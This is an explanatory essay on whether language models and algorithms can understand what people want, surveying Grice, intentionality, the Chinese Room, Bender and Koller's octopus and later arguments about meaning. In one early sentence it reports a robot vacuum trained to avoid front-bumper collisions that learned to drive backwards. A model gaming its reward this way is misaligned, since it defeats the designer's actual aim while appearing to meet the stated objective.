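# Whether machines can understand what humans want, and whether algorithms can understand at all

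## What it means to understand what someone wants

Understanding what someone wants means working out what they are trying to bring about from what they say and do. People do this all day and rarely notice, but philosophers and computer scientists have long disagreed about whether a machine could do it. The disagreement became practical once language models, which are programs that produce text by predicting the next word, began to handle ordinary requests from the public. One camp thinks that only a person, with a body, a life and something to lose, can understand a want. Another thinks this understanding is an ability that a machine could share and might one day have to a greater degree than people. The argument also extends to animals, because some researchers hope to use machine learning to translate the clicks of sperm whales, and people disagree about what such a translation would prove.

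Much of this disagreement is real. Some of it comes from people using "want", "mean" and "understand" for different things.

### One request at an airport

Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, imagine a frustrated traveller who asks, "Is there any way to get to Terminal B faster?" Taken literally, this is a yes-or-no question about whether a faster way exists. "Yes" would be true but useless, because the traveller wants to be told the quickest route. Speakers constantly phrase requests as questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) gives the example "Could you close the door?", to which people normally respond by closing the door.

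The traveller asking for directions to Terminal B wants to catch a flight. Kunievsky and Evans point out that she might instead have complained that the terminal is far away and asked about shortcuts, or asked only how to reach the gate for flight 718. They count all of these as expressions of one intent, finding the fastest path. But the fastest path to Terminal B won't help her catch flight 718 if the airline has just moved it to Terminal C. An attendant who gives her perfect directions to Terminal B does what she asked but makes her miss her plane. An attendant who understands her aim will tell her about the change, even though that doesn't answer her question.

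"Intent" usually covers both a speaker's request and their aim, which is what they are trying to bring about rather than what their words literally say. Kunievsky and Evans use the term more narrowly in their formal measure of intent comprehension, to mean the responses a user wants.

Programmers know well that an instruction can differ from what the person giving it wants. In the Quanta Magazine article *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls an old computer with a command called DWIM, or "Do What I Mean", for guessing what the user had meant by a faulty instruction. She also describes a programmer who wanted his robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture. He set up a neural network that rewarded speed and penalised collisions of the front bumper, and the robot started driving backwards.

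What would be good for the traveller may differ from both what she asked for and what she is aiming at. If she has chest pains, for example, she shouldn't be running for any plane. Mitchell notes that people often act against their own values, and that their values change over a lifetime. So even knowing exactly what someone wants doesn't settle what would benefit them or who gets to decide.

### How a speaker means something

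The standard account of what a speaker means, as distinct from what the words mean, comes from the British philosopher Paul Grice. His paper *Meaning* (Grice, 1957) first distinguishes two uses of the word "mean". Spots on the skin mean measles, but if the patient turns out not to have measles, the spots didn't mean that after all. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, and they still mean this if the conductor has miscounted. Grice wanted to explain the second kind of meaning, and he developed his account by proposing conditions and finding counterexamples to them.

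Grice first proposed that to mean something is to intend to produce a belief in someone. This is too weak, because a man who leaves another man's handkerchief near a murder scene intends the detective to believe something but hasn't told the detective anything. So Grice added that the speaker must also intend the audience to recognise this intention. That is still too weak. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he intends her to believe that John is dead and no doubt intends her to recognise that intention, but he is showing her that John is dead, not telling her.

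Grice thought that the hearer's recognition of the speaker's intention must also help produce the intended effect. He compared showing a man a photograph of his wife with another man and drawing him a picture of the same scene. The photograph would convince the husband even if he found it lying about. The drawing will convince him only if he takes it as an attempt to inform him, since otherwise it is just a doodle. Grice wanted to say that somebody meant something only in the case of the drawing. To mean something, then, a speaker must intend an effect in the hearer, intend the hearer to recognise that intention, and intend this recognition to help bring the effect about.

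The effect can be an action or a belief. A policeman can stop a car by standing in its way or by waving at it, but only the wave works by getting the driver to see what the policeman wants. The traveller's question works like the wave. She intends the attendant to tell her the route, to see that she wants this, and to have that as his reason for telling her. If she had only stood there looking lost and hoped that someone would help, she would have been closer to another of Grice's cases, in which a child who feels faint lets its mother see how pale it is.

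Grice also held that only a speaker's primary intention counts towards what the speaker means. If a speaker gives someone information to get that person to do something further, the further result is not part of the meaning. Catching the flight is the traveller's aim but not part of her meaning, so a hearer can understand her perfectly in Grice's sense without knowing anything about flight 718.

The philosopher Stephen Schiffer raised a series of counterexamples to the account, one of which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts. Alice wants Bob to leave the room, so she sings "Moon Over Miami" in a voice he hates. She wants him to realise that she wants him gone, and she wants this to be his reason for going. But she also wants him to believe, wrongly, that she is relying on the awful noise to drive him out. Alice has all the intentions Grice requires, but she hasn't told Bob to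 leave, because she is hiding one of them. Schiffer concluded that the intentions must be common knowledge, meaning that both parties know of them, each knows that the other knows, and so on. Grice disagreed, though he revised his definition on other points.

Every version has much the same implication for machines. Meaning something requires having intentions about another mind, and understanding a speaker requires recognising those intentions. Because these are separate abilities, someone could consistently hold that a machine has no intentions, and so never means anything by its output, but is good at recognising what people mean.

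### How a hearer fills in the rest

Listeners also understand a great deal that speakers don't say. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) describes a man standing beside a stalled car who says that he is out of petrol. A passer-by replies, "There is a garage round the corner." The passer-by has said only where a garage is, but the driver infers that it is probably open and has petrol to sell.

Grice explained this by a background assumption, the Cooperative Principle, that people in a conversation try to contribute what its purpose calls for. More specific maxims fall under it: give enough information but not too much, say what you believe and have evidence for, be relevant, and be clear. The driver can reason that the remark would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought the garage was shut. Since there is no sign that the passer-by is being unhelpful, he must think that the garage is open,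 or at least may be. The passer-by can expect the driver to work this out and has done nothing to prevent it, so he has conveyed it. Grice called what a speaker conveys in this way an implicature. A speaker can cancel one without contradiction, for instance by adding "but I don't know whether it's open".

To work this out, the driver needs the ordinary meaning of the words, the maxims, the setting and some background knowledge about garages. He must also assume that both men have all this available and know that they do. This shared information is their common ground. Part of the dispute is how much common ground people have with a machine, or with a whale.

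Grice required only that a hearer *could* work out an implicature by argument, and he allowed that people often grasp it intuitively. His account therefore doesn't settle what has to happen inside a hearer, and a machine that reached the right interpretation in some other way would not fail his test for that reason alone.

### Being about something

Philosophers call the property of being about something "intentionality". Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, gives as examples of things that have it a name, a belief about the weather in a city, a line on a map and the needle of a fuel gauge. The word resembles "intention", but an intention, which is about something such as a future action, is only one kind of thing that has intentionality. Beliefs, hopes and fears have it too.

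Beliefs and wants are about the world in different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* explains this with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A shopper uses a list to decide what goes into the bag, and a detective following the shopper writes a list to record what is in it. If the list and the bag don't match, the shopper should change the bag, and the detective should change the list. Wants are like the shopper's list, and beliefs are like the detective's. The airport attendant has to keep track of both, because the traveller wants to be on flight 718 and falsely believes that it leaves from Terminal B. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend, and to use this to predict what they will do.

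The Austrian philosopher Franz Brentano proposed in 1874 that all mental states, and only mental states, have intentionality, meaning that they are about something. Maps and fuel gauges seem to be counterexamples, since they are about things but aren't mental states. The usual reply is that they have only derived intentionality, which depends on the intentionality of something else. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality as the mark of the mental* explains that a book's sentences, for example, are about things only because writers and readers interpret them. Original intentionality has no such dependence, and thoughts are the standard candidate for it.

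Grice's work offers one explanation of how language gets its meaning from minds. Words mean what they do in a community because of what speakers mean by them, and speakers mean what they do because of their intentions. Speaks reports wide agreement that some account of this kind is right, but serious objections to the particular versions. Philosophers agree less about where original intentionality comes from. Brentano, on the usual reading, thought that nothing more basic could explain it. Jerry Fodor wrote that "if aboutness is real, it must really be something else," and most recent philosophers likewise look for an explanation in causes, biological functions or the like.

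The words "Terminal B" on a screen are about Terminal B, just as they are on a sign. The dispute is whether anything inside the machine is about Terminal B without people giving it that meaning.

### What a language model is

A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of words. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, gives the formula:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

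The probability of a whole text is the probability of its first word, times that of the second given the first, and so on to the end. (Real systems work with tokens, which are often pieces of words.) The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and repeatedly adjusts these numbers based on the surrounding text, so that "play" gets a different representation in "the children play" than in "theatrical play". In training, the model has to predict the next word of a text, such as the word after "the cat sat on the". A training procedure then changes the model's parameters to make the right word more probable, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. To write, the model picks a word according to its predicted probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

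Developers then usually train the model further, often on people's judgements of its answers, so that it follows instructions. Schüle thinks this later training mainly controls the output and barely changes the model's grasp of word meaning, though he notes that other philosophers disagree. The later training certainly affects what models can do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, including letting a model use more computing power while it produces an answer. "It only predicts the next word" accurately describes the first stage of training but leaves out much of how developers make current systems.

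### Algorithms, programs and running systems

The question "Can an algorithm understand?" combines separate questions about algorithms, programs and running systems. An algorithm is an abstract procedure, such as long division, that exists whether or not anyone carries it out. A program is a particular version of a procedure that a computer can execute. A language model's program includes the billions of numbers set by training. A running system is the program executing on hardware, with a traveller typing into it, a record of the conversation so far, and perhaps access to the airport's departure board.

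Whether a machine can understand what someone wants might reasonably have different answers for an abstract procedure, the general design of a language model, a trained model, and a trained model connected to other systems. Nothing happens in an abstract procedure, and nobody talks to it. The general design of a language model is the same before and after training, so if trained models understand anything, the design alone can't explain it. A trained model can't find out by itself that flight 718 changed terminals this morning, but it can if it is connected to the departure board.

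In *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues similarly distinguish between a general technique, a particular trained model, a trained model with outside resources such as the internet, and a combination of models, tools or people treated as one unit. Treated as one unit, the attendant and his computer might understand a request that neither would understand alone. These categories are hard to tell apart in practice, because a product that looks like one model may pass each query to one of several.

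### Three questions that often get mixed up

Whether an algorithm, a program or a running system can understand anything depends on what "understand" means and on what minds are. Experiments can test how well machines infer what people intend. Whether understanding what someone wants also makes a machine care about it is a question about motives.

An example from Chen and colleagues shows how people can have all the test results and still disagree about what understanding is. Two systems predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks the answer up in a table of past measurements and gets 83% of a test right. The other uses Newton's law, d = ½gt², and gets only 76%, because the formula leaves out air resistance. Two imaginary scientists accept these scores but disagree about which system has the deeper understanding. One chooses the table, because she thinks the score is at least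 part of what understanding is. The other chooses the formula, because he thinks a score is only evidence of what is inside the system. A test with times missing from the table would separate the two systems, but the scientists could still disagree about whether passing it *is* understanding or only a sign of it.

Understanding what someone wants is also different from caring about it. A con artist may know exactly what a lonely widower wants and rely on that knowledge to deceive him. The philosopher Nick Bostrom holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a very capable machine might understand people perfectly and not care about them. Mitchell doubts that intelligence and goals can be separated so cleanly, because in humans, at least, intelligence is closely tied to goals, values and a social upbringing.

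The main positions on what understanding requires are these:

- John Searle held that running a program is never enough, because a program only handles symbols and their meaning plays no part in what it does.
- Some philosophers hold that only a being with a life of its own, to whom things matter, can understand what another being wants.
- Some followers of Ludwig Wittgenstein hold that words have their use within a form of life, the activities and reactions that people share, and that understanding takes a place in it.
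- Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by what it does in a system, whatever the system is made of.
- On ability accounts, to understand something is to be able to do the right things with it, such as answer new questions about it.
- On model accounts, understanding lies in having the right internal representation of the thing.
- Some add a requirement about history: the ability or representation must have come from suitable contact with the thing itself.
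- Others add a requirement about experience, so that nobody fully understands grief, for example, without having felt something like it.

Several of these are compatible. Chen and colleagues take no side, but allow that "understanding" may have more than one legitimate sense. If it does, a machine could understand the traveller in one sense but not in another.

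## The argument that programs handle symbols without meaning anything

In the late 1970s Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about simple stories. Suppose a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives badly burned, and he storms out without paying. People asked whether he ate it say no, although the story doesn't say. Schank's programs could answer such questions because his team had given them information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that the programs literally understood the stories. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the American philosopher John Searle (1980) argued that the programs understood nothing, and that no program could make a computer understand.

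### A man who can't read Chinese

Searle imagines that he is locked in a room. He knows no Chinese and can't tell Chinese writing from meaningless squiggles. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching symbols to other symbols by their shapes. He follows the rules to work out which symbols to pass back. He doesn't know that the people outside call the batches "a script", "a story" and "questions", or that they call what he returns "answers". After some practice, his answers are as good as a native speaker's.

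The same people also give him stories and questions in English, and to an outsider his answers in both languages look equally good. But he understands only the English stories. When he answers in Chinese, he is doing just what a computer does when it runs the program, so he concludes that running the program isn't enough for understanding.

Suppose the traveller who wants to get to Terminal B faster writes her question in Chinese and pushes it under the door. A slip comes back with correct directions, and she catches her flight. Searle could agree that the slip was useful to her, but he argues that nobody in the room knew she wanted to go anywhere.

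Ten years later, Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, set the argument out in three premises:

1. Computer programs are formal. They consist of rules for manipulating symbols, and the rules take no account of what the symbols mean.
2. Human minds have contents. A thought about the last election, for example, is about that election.
3. Formal operations on symbols don't amount to content and aren't enough to produce it.

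It follows that running a program is not enough for having a mind. The first premise is about rules such as "print a 0, move one square to the left and erase a 1", which would be the same whether the digits stood for a bank balance or a chess move. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, and the room is the evidence for it, because the man carries out all the formal operations without knowing what the symbols mean. Searle adds that at one level this premise is true by definition, since "formal" elements are those with no meaning of their own. That makes the premise harder to reject, but it also lets critics accept it and ask instead whether a running computer is only formal.

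Searle argues only against what he calls strong AI, the view that a mind is nothing more than the right program, so anything running that program must have a mind. He doesn't argue, as people often suppose, that machines can't think. He says brains are machines and they think, and he regards it as "up for grabs" whether people could build a thinking machine out of something else, such as silicon. He also accepts that understanding comes in degrees. He understands English well, French less well and German worse still, but he thinks the computer's understanding is zero.

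### Whether the whole room understands

The most common objection to Searle's argument, the "systems reply", is that the system as a whole understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. The man is only one part of that system, which also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols.

Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger. Searle also thinks the reply implies that far too many things understand. Someone could describe a stomach as processing information, with an input, a program and an output, but nobody thinks stomachs understand things.

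The answer about memorising relies on the inference that if the man doesn't understand, nothing in him does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, several philosophers reject that inference. A part of a person can do something that the person can't. Jack Copeland's example is that parts of our brains solve the equations we need to catch a cricket ball, even though most of us couldn't solve them if asked.

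David Cole imagines people outside the room asking in Chinese how tall the speaker is and what the speaker had for breakfast. The answers wouldn't describe Searle's own height or breakfast. If Searle ran a program that also answered questions in Korean, the Korean answers might express quite different memories and include a statement that the speaker knows no Chinese. Cole concludes that if running the program creates any understanding, it belongs to a new mind, not to Searle. Philosophers call this the virtual mind reply, and Tim Maudlin says that Searle never adequately answered it. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that a person's work could produce a separate understanding without affecting that person's own consciousness.

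The man's ignorance, then, doesn't settle whether there is any understanding of Chinese in the room, and neither do Cole's examples, which show only whose understanding it would be if there were any. This stalemate is worse for Searle, because he said he had a "simple and decisive refutation" of strong AI.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) attributes the stalemate to the lack of a shared criterion of understanding, and examines what the rulebook would have to contain. A Chinese speaker could ask the room for 7,823 + 4,567, or any of infinitely many other sums. No finite list of ready-made answers could cover them all, so the rulebook must include a method for adding. But a man could follow a method for adding unfamiliar numerals without realising that he was adding, so Searle's question remains open.

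### Recipes, cakes and simulated digestion

Other critics accept that formal rules have no meaning but deny that a computer is just a set of formal rules. A program does nothing until a computer runs it, and a running computer is a physical system in which some electrical states cause others. David Chalmers makes this point with a parody, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats: recipes are formal, nothing formal is enough to make something crumbly, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake.

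Searle replies that the same program could run on very different physical systems, including water pipes with a man turning the taps. If the physical details of one machine gave it understanding, the program alone would still not be enough. He also distinguishes simulating something from doing it. A perfect computer simulation of digestion won't digest a pizza, and he sees no reason why a simulation of understanding should understand.

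But anything with the right organisation can do some things, as an artificial heart really does pump blood. Chalmers proposes that a simulation of something is the real thing when being that thing depends only on how a system's parts work together, whatever they are made of. Functionalists think that understanding is like this, while Searle thinks it is more like digestion. We can't settle which of them is right by imagining the Chinese room, because people who imagine it already lean one way or the other.

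The argument also applies to neural networks such as language models, which learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Searle imagined a "Chinese gym" full of English speakers, each doing the job of one node in a network. None of them knows any Chinese, and one man with enough time could do all their calculations himself. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland replied that such scenes are a poor guide to large, fast systems. Waving a magnet in a dark room produces no visible light, even though light is made of electromagnetic waves. The comparison shows that our intuition about the gym might be wrong, but it gives no reason to think that the gym understands.

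### Giving the room eyes and hands

Perhaps the man doesn't know what the Chinese word for hamburger means because he has never had a chance to connect the word with a hamburger. Defenders of the "robot reply" would put the computer inside a robot with a camera and arms, so that it could learn words as a child does, by seeing and handling things.

Searle responds that this already concedes his main point, since it adds a connection to the world that no program has by itself. He also thinks the connection wouldn't produce understanding. Suppose some of the symbols the man receives come from the robot's camera, and some of the symbols he sends out move its legs. He doesn't know this. To him they are just more symbols, so he understands no more than before.

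The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that a man shuffling papers inside the robot's head is the wrong sort of connection between symbols and the world. The failure of this one connection doesn't show that every connection would fail. But nobody knew which connections were the right ones, and Fodor later gave up this version of the reply.

The man lacks what is often called grounding, which is whatever connects symbols to the things they stand for. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the difficulty of supplying it the symbol grounding problem. His example is someone who knows no Chinese and tries to learn it from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition leads to more words the learner doesn't know. Harnad thinks symbols need a connection to the world through sensing and acting, although he has argued that a robot with grounded symbols might still lack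 the feeling of understanding.

Philosophers have developed two main kinds of theory about how a physical state could mean something. In one, a state gets its meaning from its links to other states in the same system. A state might represent kiwis because it is linked to the states for "bird" and "flightless". In the other, a state gets its meaning from its links to the outside world, so that it represents kiwis because kiwis reliably cause it in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a computer could have meaningful states on either kind of theory, but Searle accepted neither kind.

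Anyone who makes the robot reply gives up the claim that a program is enough for understanding, but that matters little to someone who only wants to know whether a machine could understand. Many machines now have some of the connections to the world that the reply requires. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses "LLM" broadly enough to include models that process images and commands for using tools, and it describes systems that act, observe the results and adjust what they do next. If the right connections to the world are enough for grounding, then whether such a system has them depends on how it is built, and the Chinese Room argument can't settle that in advance.

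### How we know about other minds

We judge from other people's behaviour that they understand Chinese. According to the "other minds reply", if a computer behaves in the same way, we should judge that it understands Chinese too.

Searle replies that he is asking what we attribute to other people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. He says it can't be only a computational process with the right output, because that process could occur without any understanding. This reasonably separates understanding from the evidence for it. But his reason for saying that the process could occur without understanding is the Chinese room thought experiment, so his reply depends on the argument it is meant to defend.

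The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Searle's answer may be too short. If aliens arrived and talked with us fluently, we would surely credit them with understanding before looking inside their heads. Evolution raises another puzzle. Natural selection acts on what animals do, so if a system that understood nothing could behave exactly like one that understood, selection could not have favoured understanding for its own sake. Searle's defenders could say that understanding is just how brains happen to produce the behaviour. That would explain why we have it, but we could not tell from behaviour whether anything built differently has it too.

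Philosophers still disagree about whether the argument as a whole works. Julian Baggini wrote that many people think functionalism never recovered from it, while Daniel Dennett called it "clearly a fallacious and misleading argument".

### An octopus on the telegraph line

Searle allowed that the room's answers might be perfect. In *Climbing towards NLU*, the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a machine that learns only from text would eventually make mistakes that reveal its lack of understanding.

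They define their terms precisely. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or the sounds of speech. Meaning is a relation between forms and what people use them to bring about:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Here $E$ is the set of expressions, $I$ is the set of communicative intents, and $M$ contains each pair $(e, i)$ in which a speaker can use $e$ to convey $i$. Understanding means working out $i$ from $e$. This resembles Grice's picture of a hearer who works out what a speaker intends. Bender and Koller argue that a system that sees only the expressions cannot learn which intents they are paired with.

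Their main illustration is a story in which two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns. In time it can predict how B will respond to almost anything A says. Then it gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

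Small talk goes well, because a reply only has to fit what came before. Next A invents a coconut catapult and sends instructions for building one. O doesn't know what a rope or a coconut is, but it has noticed that B liked to say "Cool idea, great job!" after similar messages, so it sends that. A is satisfied, but only because she reads meaning into the reply. Finally an angry bear chases her. She grabs some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. O can't connect her words with any real bear or stick, so it has nothing useful to suggest.

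By stipulation, O has a mind and is extremely clever, but it has no information about the things A and B are talking about. The octopus argument is therefore about learning, and somebody could accept it while rejecting Searle's argument. O could learn what "coconut" means if it had a good view of the islands, whereas the man in Searle's room couldn't learn anything from a camera feed that reached him as more symbols.

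Bender and Koller apply the same reasoning to computer code. They imagine a model that learns from all the well-formed Java programs on GitHub but never sees one run or an example of its inputs and outputs. They define a Java program's meaning as the function that maps its inputs to its outputs, and they argue that the model could not learn this meaning from the code alone.

### What happened to the prediction

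Bender and Koller gave the bear message to GPT-2, a language model of the time, and it generated the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

Later models do much better, and the octopus story has proved a poor forecast of what language models can do. They now write working programs, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that ChatGPT readily explains the difference between a hamburger and the word "hamburger". Current chatbots normally respond to the bear message with sensible advice. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) cites several studies in which language models solve tasks that researchers had thought required humanlike cognition, as well as failures that reveal differences from human thinking.

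Defenders of Bender and Koller's thesis can point out that current products learn from more than form. The thesis is about systems trained only to predict strings of text. The human judgements used in later training carry information about what people wanted, and many models also learn from images. This is a good defence of the thesis as stated, but it makes the thesis irrelevant to most of the systems people use. The extra information may not account for all the improvement either. Schüle notes that earlier GPT models already handled meaning in similar ways before developers added training on human feedback.

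Another possible defence is that O heard only two people chatting, while a language model learns from the writing of millions, including a lot about bears. But Bender and Koller meant their argument to hold however much text a system received. If the amount of text makes the difference, text carries more information about the world than they allowed.

They could also say that the reader supplies the answer's meaning, as A did with "Cool idea, great job!" That explains why an empty reply can seem friendly, but not why specific advice works. If A follows instructions for tying sticks together and the weapon holds, it doesn't hold because she read the message generously.

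O still couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects, and neither could a model with no camera. That matters a lot to someone who wants help finding her keys in a photograph, but very little to someone who wants help with a letter of complaint. A critic can also grant that the model gives good advice and insist that it understands nothing. That is Searle's position, whereas Bender and Koller argued that the advice would fail.

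### The bat in the window

The philosophers Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, make no prediction about how useful a machine's answers will be. They accept that the answers are fluent and informative. Their argument has two premises:

1. For words to mean something on a particular occasion, whoever produces them must have the right kinds of intentions.
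2. Language models don't have intentions of those kinds.

They conclude that the output of a language model literally means nothing.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a woman called Sita who says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks she sees the animal, but the object is a cricket bat. Everyone else present can see this and naturally takes her to be talking about the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false, because she meant the animal and there is no animal in the window. If so, her intention helps to settle what she said, even though every listener reasonably took her to be saying something else.

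Now suppose Sita can tell that the thing in the window is one kind of bat or the other but doesn't know which. It would be very odd for her simply to announce that a bat is stuck there, because to say it sincerely, she has to have one kind in mind.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the point also applies to the many words that have only one meaning. "Malik is quite tall" is true of a five-year-old boy who is 130 centimetres tall if the speaker is comparing him with other boys his age, and false if the speaker is comparing him with people in general. Even "boot" means one thing in Canada and may mean part of a car in Britain, so a speaker must intend to use one version of English. Speakers still can't mean whatever they like. Sita can't use "boot" to tell an audience in Toronto about a car, because she has no reason to expect them to understand her. The intention needn't be a conscious thought.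 It is enough that Sita has a concept of the animal and that this concept leads her to say "bat".

The second premise is more doubtful, though Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for it. A language model breaks text into tokens that often don't match meaningful units. The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, so they think nothing in it could mark its data as language. Training rewards the model for predicting tokens, so they say any beliefs it has must be about tokens. When Sita tells someone how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she draws on her memories of the subway. They think a model has no memories of places, only of which strings tend to go together.

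They also say that a model represents "bat" with the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about. That may be true when the word first enters the model, but after that "bat", like "play" in Schüle's example, can end up with one representation in a sentence about caves and another in a sentence about cricket.

This doesn't refute the second premise. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that two different lists of numbers are still just numbers, which can be interpreted in indefinitely many ways. But a critic could say much the same about the firing of neurons, and the authors think that Sita's brain contains concepts of bats. A model trained on tokens could also represent more than tokens, since keeping track of which kind of bat a story is about would help it predict the next word.

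Hattiangadi and Schoubye use an example adapted from the philosopher Hilary Putnam to explain how people can learn things from a chatbot's outputs even if those outputs are meaningless. An ant crawling across the sand happens to leave a trail that looks like the sentence about the bat. The ant has said nothing, but anyone who comes across the trail will read it as English, as if a competent speaker had written it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result ersatz meaning. Similarly, a person who asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and reads that a bat can, will sensibly assume that "bat" refers to the animal. The person learns something true, even though, in Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, nothing determines what the chatbot's word meant.

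The ant produced its sentence by accident, but a language model repeatedly gives relevant answers about flying mammals because it was trained on a vast amount of human writing. The most important reply to the argument rests on this difference.

### Borrowing words from a community

People often talk about things they know almost nothing about. Mandelkern and Linzen give an example along these lines in a 2024 paper that Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss. Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She had never heard of Peano before, and her only belief about him is false, since Gödel proved it. When she repeats the claim to her teacher, she is still talking about Peano, because she picked up the name from people who use it for him.

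Mandelkern and Linzen think that a language model can borrow words in a similar way. Each word in the text it learns from comes with a history of people using it to refer to something, so the text is more than form. On this view, the octopus was using a language whose words already had meanings. If deferring to a community takes an intention, they say, a very slight one is enough, such as a general intention to take part in the community's language. They see no clear proof either way about whether a model can have such an intention.

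Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that the reference of a word can depend on facts outside the speaker's head, but they deny that this makes intentions unnecessary. The philosopher Saul Kripke, who did much to develop this view of names, held that a person who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't talking about the emperor. Deferring to English speakers in general also can't settle which kind of bat is in the window, because English speakers use the word for both.

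Cappelen and Dever, whose 2021 book Hattiangadi and Schoubye also discuss, try to explain what a system's words refer to without appealing to intentions. They warn against assuming that theories made for humans will fit machines. They propose that a system's word can refer to the main causal source of the information linked with it in training. Much of what a model absorbed along with the name "Peano" goes back to Peano, so on this view its uses of the name refer to him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that many names have no single main source. Millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer were the main source of a model's information about the name, a model telling some other Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer.

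This is a serious problem for any theory that gives each name one permanent referent. It is less serious if the model's handling of the name varies with the conversation, as it seems to. A model given the customer's file can produce statements that fit the customer and not the boxer. Cappelen and Dever would still need to explain why that counts as reference.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue against the suggestion that a model's output inherits meaning from its training text, as a photocopy does from a book. They imagine a community whose language looks exactly like English and has the same statistical patterns, but whose words mean wildly different things. A model trained on that community's writing would end up with the same internal numbers and outputs as one trained on English. They conclude that what the words mean makes no difference to the model.

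But something similar holds for people. Putnam argued that a brain in a vat, fed with signals from a computer, might have thoughts that seemed just like ours even though its word "vat" didn't refer to vats. If history helps to fix what a word refers to, two speakers can be the same inside and still refer to different things. The imagined community shows that a model's internal numbers alone don't determine what its words refer to. To show that the words refer to nothing, Hattiangadi and Schoubye also need their second premise.

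### Meaning something and grasping what someone means

If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right and no machine ever means anything by its words, does it follow that no machine can grasp what a person means?

It doesn't follow from their argument about intentions. Say that Sita types to a chatbot, "There's a bat stuck in the window and it's flapping. What should I do?" By their own account, her intention makes her word refer to the animal, so a machine can be right or wrong about which bat she means. Advice to put on thick gloves and call a wildlife rescuer fits what she wants, and advice to call a carpenter doesn't. Whether the chatbot's own use of "bat" refers to anything is a separate question.

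People and animals can also have one of the two abilities without the other. Dogs and toddlers understand some things that they can't say. A tourist who reads a request aloud from a phrasebook, knowing what it is for, means something by it but may not understand the reply.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye do say, in passing, that language models can't interpret other people's intentions, because models learn only from text and so have no information about what words refer to. They cite Bender and Koller for this reason, so their claim depends on the octopus argument and shares its problems. Bender and Koller did write about grasping what others mean, since they define understanding as getting from an expression to the intent behind it.

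Searle's argument covers both abilities, because the man in the room doesn't understand the Chinese questions or mean anything by his answers. But Searle accepts that the answers could be perfect. Even if a machine worked out what travellers wanted better than any human attendant, he could still say that it understood nothing, and no score on a test of reading intent would count against his argument.

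Bennett (2023), in *On the Computation of Meaning, Language Models and Incomprehensible Horrors*, argues that the models of that time neither meant what they said nor understood what we mean. Bennett reasons that people's intentions grow out of their feelings, so a machine without similar feelings and experiences couldn't form similar goals, and therefore could neither mean what we mean nor fully understand it. Bennett proposes simulating human feelings in machines, but other philosophers think that a simulation wouldn't be enough, and that the machine would have to live and care about things itself.

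## The argument that understanding belongs to persons who live and care

Many people who have never heard of the Chinese room doubt that a machine could understand what they want. They think that understanding is something people do, because people have lives and care how those lives go. Philosophers have defended this view with arguments about the word "understand", about sharing a way of life and about caring. These arguments often appear together, but they don't depend on one another.

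### What sort of thing can understand

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle described a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, the libraries and the playing fields, and then asks where the university is. The visitor is looking for one more building, but the university is just the way these places and people work together. Ryle called this a category mistake, which means treating something as a kind of thing it isn't.

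The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker later accused many brain scientists of a similar mistake. Scientists often write that the brain decides, believes or interprets, but Bennett and Hacker hold that only the whole person does these things. We likewise say that a runner won a race, not that her legs did, even though she needed them to win.

Applied to machines, the argument is:

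1. "Understands" is a word for something that a whole living being does. We say it of someone because of how she acts, answers and reacts.
2. An algorithm is not a living being, and neither is a program or a part of a computer.
3. To say that something of the wrong kind understands is a category mistake. It is confused, like saying that the number seven is asleep.

So it makes no sense to say that an algorithm understands what a traveller wants. No test score could count against this argument, because a machine that handled every request perfectly would still be the wrong kind of thing to understand them.

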